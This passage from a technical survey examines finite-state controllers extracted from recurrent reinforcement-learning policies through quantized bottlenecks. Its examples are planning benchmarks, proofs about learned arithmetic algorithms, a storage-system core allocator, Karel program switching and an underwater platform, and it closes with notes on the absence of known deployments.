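| Network, smaller | 17,000 | 2,200 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −7.70 |
| Network, larger | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 21,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

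The controllers lose about 1% to 5% of the networks' values, and they beat the planner on the five largest problems. The planner does much better on Rocks, but it also beat the network there, so the extraction did not cause the gap. Hudák and colleagues could not get Carr and colleagues' method to run, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods.

These controllers are hard to read even with only three memory states, because their actions depend on the observation as well as the memory. The Evade controller needs a table of 3 × 158,000 entries. Most of the policy is in how it responds to each observation. Hudák and colleagues encouraged this by giving the extraction network large ordinary layers, so that it could encode as much as possible without memory. Their results table leaves out controllers with one memory state, which would show how much the memory contributes.

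They also extracted controllers with Alergia, an older algorithm that arranges the recorded sequences in a tree and merges branches with statistically similar continuations. Its results were similar or slightly worse, and it doesn't let the researcher choose the controller's size. On Maze, it produced a controller with 20 memory states and a value of 8.52, while the three-state controller reached 8.54.

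The gap between the network and the controller widens when one controller has to work for a whole family of problems, such as a grid with the obstacles in different places. For such families, Lexpop repeatedly trains the network, extracts a controller, searches the family for the problem on which the controller does worst, and adds that problem to the training set. In one family of 7,056 obstacle-avoidance problems, the gap grew as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues then trained the same extraction network without the discrete layer, so that its memory stayed continuous. This version matched the original policy, so the gap came from the limit on memory, which was 10 states for this family, rather than from the imitation training.

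This result is relevant to the unreadable machines from Lunar Lander and stochastic Atari because it shows that some recurrent policies use more memory than a small machine can hold. It also shows that a researcher can test for this by removing only the discrete layer. Despite the gap, the controllers outperformed the best earlier method on the largest family, which has 262,000 states per problem. Their average worst-case value was −87, compared with −2,114 for the earlier method.

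### What a verified controller says about the network

A guarantee from a model checker applies to the controller and the model together. Carr and colleagues state that it does not carry over directly to the network. The easiest way to benefit from the guarantee is to run the controller instead of the network, which loses a few percent of the value in most of Lexpop's single problems.

A controller that closely imitates a network can still have a very different success probability. Suppose the two would take the same action with probability 99.9% at any step. Over the 600 steps that Lexpop's simulations allow, the probability that they never differ is 0.999^600, or about 55%. After the first different action, their outcomes could be entirely different, so their success probabilities could be up to 45 percentage points apart. In practice most differences are harmless, and the simulated and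 exact values in the table are close. But closeness in simulation is the same kind of evidence that was available before verification.

The guarantee also provides little information about how the network works inside, because Carr and colleagues' loop stops at any controller that meets the requirement, whether or not it handles memory as the network does. Several controllers of different sizes can have the same value, just as a reactive machine and an open-loop machine could both win at Pong.

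### Proofs for tasks of any length

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) comes closest to extending a guarantee from the extracted controller to the network. Its networks learn algorithms in which a controller moves around an unlimited grid of cells, and at each step reads one symbol, writes one and moves. They are trained on an expert program's observations and actions, but not its internal states. After training on 25 demonstrations of binary addition with numbers of at most three digits, one network correctly added 5,000-digit numbers. Another learned to simulate Turing machines, simple abstract computers that can carry out any algorithm.

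Papazov and colleagues mainly use a network that has one matrix A[x] for each symbol x and updates its memory by multiplication, h_t = A[x_t] h_(t−1). They extract finite-state controllers from these networks in two ways.

The first method groups hidden vectors by distance. The researchers run the network on many inputs, record its hidden vectors, and link any two that are closer than a threshold ε. Each set of linked vectors becomes a state, with the transitions that its vectors made. If one state and symbol lead to two different actions, the threshold was too large, so the program halves it and starts again. If a state and symbol lead to several next states, the program merges those states and checks again for conflicts. Transitions that never occurred stay undefined. When the program simplifies the machine, it merges two states only if they have transitions defined for the same symbols.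 This rule avoids the guesses about undefined transitions that affected the minimized Atari machines.

The second way, annealing, works for a variant in which every column of every matrix is a set of probabilities. After normal training, the network is trained for another 5,000 steps with a penalty of 1 − Σ p_i² on each column. A column of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a penalty of 0.46, while (1, 0, 0) has none. The weight of the penalty rises from 0.00001 to 100,000, which gradually pushes nearly all the probability in each column onto one entry. The largest entry then gives the next state or the action. Annealing has succeeded only on tasks much simpler than Atari.

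| Task | States in the expert | States after grouping by distance | States after annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Simulating Turing machines | 15 | 44 | 28 |

All of these controllers have more states than the expert but behave exactly like it on every valid input. Papazov and colleagues prove this for eight controllers, which also cover decimal arithmetic. The grid is unlimited, so the controller and its environment do not form a finite Markov chain, and a model checker can't list all the situations. Papazov and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of such controllers, how long the test inputs must be to guarantee that the two always agree.

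The proofs use induction. They divide the expert's work into phases, such as "carry a 1 to the left", and match each phase with one or more states of the extracted controller. They show that every step allowed in a phase produces the same action in both machines and leads to another matched pair. If the machines also start in a matched pair, they produce the same actions on inputs of any length. The proof for the 22-state binary addition controller uses 27 phases and 50 checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments, and a program confirms the finite checks.

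Extending a proof to the network itself requires an assumption about how the network behaves on inputs of every length. For grouping by distance, the assumption is that further runs would not change the extracted machine. The evidence for this varies by task. The machine for simulating Turing machines stopped changing after 23 of 100 runs, but the one for decimal multiplication was still changing at about run 1,870 of 2,000.

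For annealing, the assumption is that the network's memory always stays close to a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The network then picks the right action as long as

ε + 2ρ < μ

Here ε is the largest distance the memory drifts from that vector, ρ is the largest rounding error in the action scores, and μ is the smallest margin by which the right action's score exceeds any other's. After annealing, μ is almost exactly 1, so the network can tolerate a lot of drift.

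Drift can accumulate. In the annealed arithmetic networks, each column has more than 0.99999988 of its probability on one entry. If every step added the maximum drift allowed, about 0.00000024, the total would reach 1 after roughly 4 million steps, and adding two 5,000-digit numbers takes 50 million steps. A proof for the network would therefore have to show that the errors stay small or cancel out over a long run, and so far only experiments support this.

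## Extracted machines in engineering: a storage system and program-based agents

Model checking needs a complete mathematical description of the task, which engineers often don't have. Even without one, they may prefer a finite-state machine to a neural network because they can read and correct the machine and run it without the network. Three research groups have applied quantized bottlenecks to such problems, all in simulation.

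### Moving processor cores in a storage system

*Learning-Aided Heuristics Design for Storage System* (2021) presents work at Huawei on a storage system that divides its processor cores among three levels. When the load shifts between levels, some cores may be underused while others are overloaded. An agent moves cores between levels to finish a workload as quickly as possible.

The researchers assumed that storage systems normally need algorithms that human experts can interpret, so they used the trained network only to extract a machine, which then made the decisions in the network's place. Koul and colleagues, by contrast, mainly wanted to understand the network.

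The policy has a GRU with 128 memory units and quantized bottlenecks of 64 three-valued units each. The memory bottleneck is therefore half as wide as the vector it encodes, whereas the memory bottlenecks in the Atari networks were wider than their input. The extracted machine has five states, each with one action. A core can move between the three levels in six ways, so the machine never uses at least one of these moves.

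Over ten workloads, the extracted machine took 0.88% longer to finish than the neural policy. It was about 11.5% faster than a finite-state machine that experts designed by hand. If the handcrafted machine takes 100 minutes, the extracted one takes about 88.5 and the neural policy about 87.7, so the extracted machine keeps roughly 94% of the neural policy's advantage over the handcrafted one.

The comparison with the handcrafted machine matters most because both machines are small enough for an engineer to read, so choosing the extracted one sacrifices no transparency. The main weakness is that the researchers simulated the workloads, although they call them real. The 0.88% gap is so small that a mismatch between the simulator and the physical system could easily outweigh it.

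### Observations the machine has never met

A machine that runs without its network needs a rule for observations that did not occur during recording. The Huawei researchers replaced each unseen observation with the nearest recorded one, and the machine made the transition it had for the recorded one.

Suppose, in an invented example, that an observation consists of the loads on the three levels. The machine has arrows for the observations (0.9, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8, 0.5), and it now receives (0.8, 0.5, 0.3). The new observation is 0.14 from the first and 0.62 from the second, so the machine follows the arrow for the first.

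Matching to the nearest observation is more reasonable than the guesses that result from minimization, which ignore the observation. It assumes that similar loads call for similar responses, which is plausible for a storage system. The same assumption would be much less plausible for raw Atari frames, since two frames can differ in only a few pixels and still need different actions.

The rule also has weaknesses. The distance depends on the units, so a request size in kilobytes would outweigh a load between 0 and 1 unless someone rescaled it. Some observation is always the nearest, however far away it is, so the machine will act without warning on a workload unlike any seen before. A simple safeguard would be to set a maximum distance, beyond which the system returns to its default settings.

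The storage results are also more informative than the scores of the minimized Atari machines, which replayed recorded games. The storage machine's completion times include the effects of any guesses it made on unseen observations.

### Giving the states a meaning

The extraction produces states with numbers instead of names. The Huawei researchers interpreted them by averaging observations in three places:

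- over the steps before the machine reaches the state, which shows the history that leads there;
- over the arrows into the state (the fan-in), which shows what triggers the change;
- over the arrows out of the state (the fan-out), which shows what ends it.

Comparing the last two averages can suggest what change leads the machine to leave the state. If the load on one level is high on entry and low on exit, the state probably serves to relieve that level.

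Two of the five states, S2 and S3, did not fit the obvious rule, and the researchers needed the wider context of the averages to explain them. An action that looks wrong for the current observation may still make sense given what came before. For example, a policy with memory can send a core when the load has climbed to 0.6 but not when it has fallen to 0.6. An engineer who looked only at the current load would think one of these choices was a mistake. Experts can learn from an extracted machine in such cases, since a person writing rules by hand would probably begin with the current load.

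However, averages can mislead when a state covers dissimilar situations. If a machine enters a state when a level's load is either 0.1 or 0.9, the average is 0.5, which describes neither case. Similarly, one state in the minimized Ms. Pac-Man machine covered four unrelated game situations. An explanation based on averages is also only a hypothesis until someone tests it. One could test it by changing the action of S2 or S3 and rerunning the workloads, much as Danesh and colleagues removed branches at decision points and checked the score.

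The storage problem suits this kind of interpretation because its inputs, such as load, are quantities that engineers already understand and that still mean something when averaged. Averaging several hundred Atari frames mostly produces a blur.

### Choosing among readable programs

*Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the bottleneck for a narrower purpose. The agent is a simulated robot in Karel, a grid world where it moves around, picks up markers and puts them down. It runs short, readable programs from a small set, with instructions such as "move", "turn left" and "repeat while the front is clear". A neural network takes the grid and the program that has just finished as input, then chooses the next program or ends the episode.

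*Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework*, a 2024 successor paper by Lin and colleagues, explains that they added an extraction step because the programs are readable but the network that switches between them is not.

They applied the method of Koul and colleagues only to the observations. The memory is the last program chosen, which is already discrete, so it needs no bottleneck. The network compresses the grid into 32 numbers, and a bottleneck of adjustable width turns these into a code. Recording the codes gives a table with one row per program, and a final step merges codes to simplify the table. A wider bottleneck loses less performance but gives a more complicated diagram.

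This avoids much of the trouble with the machines extracted from Atari policies. The researchers choose the number of states in advance, and each state is a program, so its meaning is known from the start. No states need to be merged, and the tables are small, with at most 155 cells.

The papers include diagrams for three long tasks. In Farmer, the robot repeatedly fills the grid with markers and then collects them. In Inf-DoorKey, it alternately picks up and places markers to open passages between four chambers. In Inf-Harvester, it collects markers while new ones keep appearing. The scores below come from the 2024 paper. The maximum is 1, and each score is an average over five training runs.

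| Task | Programs | Observation symbols in the diagram | Score with programs in random order | Score with the switching network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 5 | 31 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Inf-DoorKey | 5 | 11 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Inf-Harvester | 3 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The programs are nearly useless in random order, so performance depends heavily on the switching rule, and the rule is worth extracting. In one sequence that Lin and colleagues print for Inf-DoorKey, the robot visits the four chambers by running programs 5, 3, 5, 3, 1, 4, 4, 2, 5, 4 and 5. Program 4 is followed once by itself, once by program 2 and once by program 5, so the last program doesn't determine the next one. Differences in the grid presumably explain this, though some of the variation could be chance because the network samples each program from a probability distribution.

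The diagrams are less informative than they could be. Their arrows have labels such as O1 to O31, which the captions identify only as distinct codes. A reader can see that program 4 leads to several others, but not what the robot has to encounter for each transition. Averages like those in the storage study would be an obvious fix, particularly because a Karel grid has features that can be named, such as walls and markers.

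Lin and colleagues also give no scores for the extracted machines. The scores in the table are for the neural switching network, so they don't show how much performance the codes lose. This is a serious gap, because the width of the bottleneck is meant to balance that loss against simplicity.

The 2023 paper also tested a full Moore machine network, with discrete memory and observations, as a baseline on the long tasks. It scored poorly, but this is weak evidence against quantized memory because an ordinary deep network also had trouble with some of those tasks. In the 2024 paper, a network choosing single moves scored 0.00 on two of the five long tasks and 0.17 on Inf-DoorKey.

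### An underwater platform and forces it cannot resist

*A2* (Lu and Liu, 2020) studies a floating underwater platform of the kind that might inspect bridge piles. The controller has to hold the platform in place against forces that can exceed its thrust. In the simulation, the thrusters can push with up to 2 newtons along each of three axes, while the disturbance along each axis is a wave that peaks at 2.6 to 3 newtons. The controller is a GRU policy trained by reinforcement learning. It observes only position and velocity, so it has to infer the disturbance from how the platform moves.

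Here the outputs are continuous too, so Lu and Liu had to quantize the actions as well as the observations and the memory. They wanted few actions, because more actions mean more states. With three units in the action bottleneck, there are 27 possible actions, and the penalties for drifting off position nearly doubled. With four units there are 81, and the loss was about 10%.

They also added a second term to the error that the memory QBN minimizes for each memory vector h:

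L = ‖h − Q(h)‖ + 10 × ‖h − Q(Q(h))‖

Q(h) is the QBN's reconstruction of h. The second term, weighted ten times as heavily as the first, measures the error after h has passed through the QBN twice. During play, the GRU computes each new memory from a reconstructed one, and the QBN then reconstructs the result, so an error that grows on the second pass could get worse with every step. Lu and Liu found that the network behaved more consistently under different disturbances with this training. The fully quantized network collected about 12% less reward than the original, and its largest distance from the target late in an episode was 8% greater.

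Part of the quantized network differs more from the original than in the Atari work. Inserting the observation and action bottlenecks made performance 31% worse, and Lu and Liu repaired this by training on the task's rewards. With this training, the network can learn new ways of scoring well, which Koul and colleagues' fine-tuning avoids.

In 400 episodes of 200 steps, the network used 16,931 memory codes, 15,619 observation codes and 80 of the 81 actions. The transition table would have about 264 million cells, and the 80,000 steps can fill at most 0.03% of them. Minimization reduced the memory codes to 114 states, though another passage of the paper gives 91. Since 80 actions need at least 80 states, either figure is close to the minimum. But the merging is mostly guesswork because so few cells are filled.

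A machine with 114 states and 2,047 observation symbols was still too large to read, so Lu and Liu kept only the states that at least 17 of 20 episodes visited, which left six. One is the start state, whose action is close to zero. In the other five, every thruster pushes against the disturbance at full force. These states occur when the disturbance is near or above the thrusters' limit.

In 14 of the 20 episodes, the platform settled into a repeating cycle among these states, with three patterns overall. Lu and Liu point out that engineers had already designed controllers that switch between modes this way for systems whose actuators are often at their limit. The extraction thus connects the learned policy to an established part of control theory, which a plot of the policy's 64 memory values would not do.

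The cycles are less striking than they sound, because the disturbance is periodic and almost any controller that opposed it would show a cycle. If time in the paper's formula is in seconds, each disturbance repeats every 4 to 8 seconds and an episode lasts 10 seconds, so a cycle driven by the disturbance can complete at most two and a half rounds.

The six states also only summarize the full machine. Lu and Liu draw an arrow from one to another if the full machine can get there, even through other states, so the result can't be used to control the platform or be scored. It also depends on the choice of threshold. The waves start at random points, so over many episodes they should push equally often towards each of the eight combinations of directions, but only five combinations appear among the key states. The missing three may be spread over several states that each fell short of 17 episodes.

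### No known deployments

There seems to be no public record from 2024 to 2026 of a product or industrial plant that runs a machine extracted from a recurrent policy through quantized bottlenecks, though a company could be using one without publishing it. The recent work that uses these machines, or closely related ones, is research on planning problems and algorithm learning, such as the studies by Hudák and colleagues and by Papazov and colleagues described in the previous section.

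One reason may be that engineers can often use the learned policy directly. Bera, Nadig and Mutlu (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Intelligent Memory System Design*, propose small learned policies for computer memory, including one that decides where to place data in a storage system with several types of device. These policies did better than the best earlier human-designed rules, with modest extra hardware. This is close to the Huawei problem, but Bera and colleagues want to replace fixed human-designed rules, while the Huawei researchers wanted to end up with readable rules.

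Where readability matters, other methods achieve it without a bottleneck. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, search directly for factory scheduling programs. They define a small language for scheduling rules, use local search to find programs with missing numbers, and then tune those numbers. Because the language includes rules that factories already use, its symbols have meanings from the start. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a trained network, as the bottleneck method does, but turns it into symbolic rules for controlling a mobile phone network. It extracts the rule for each control setting separately because a joint search would be too large, and a later step enforces the constraints between them.

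Extracted machines seem well suited to particle accelerators, where operators want to check that a policy's decisions follow from the physics before they hand over control. However, the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) found no deployment that had evaluated an explanation of its learned policy. It suggests training a compact student network to imitate a larger one, so that the small policy could be both readable and fast enough for the control loop.

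The survey also reports that rounding such a controller's inputs tends to do more damage than rounding its deeper layers, because it can erase the difference between similar sensor readings that require different fine adjustments. A features QBN rounds at this early stage. The storage system could tolerate coarse inputs because its decisions were few and coarse, but an accelerator may not.
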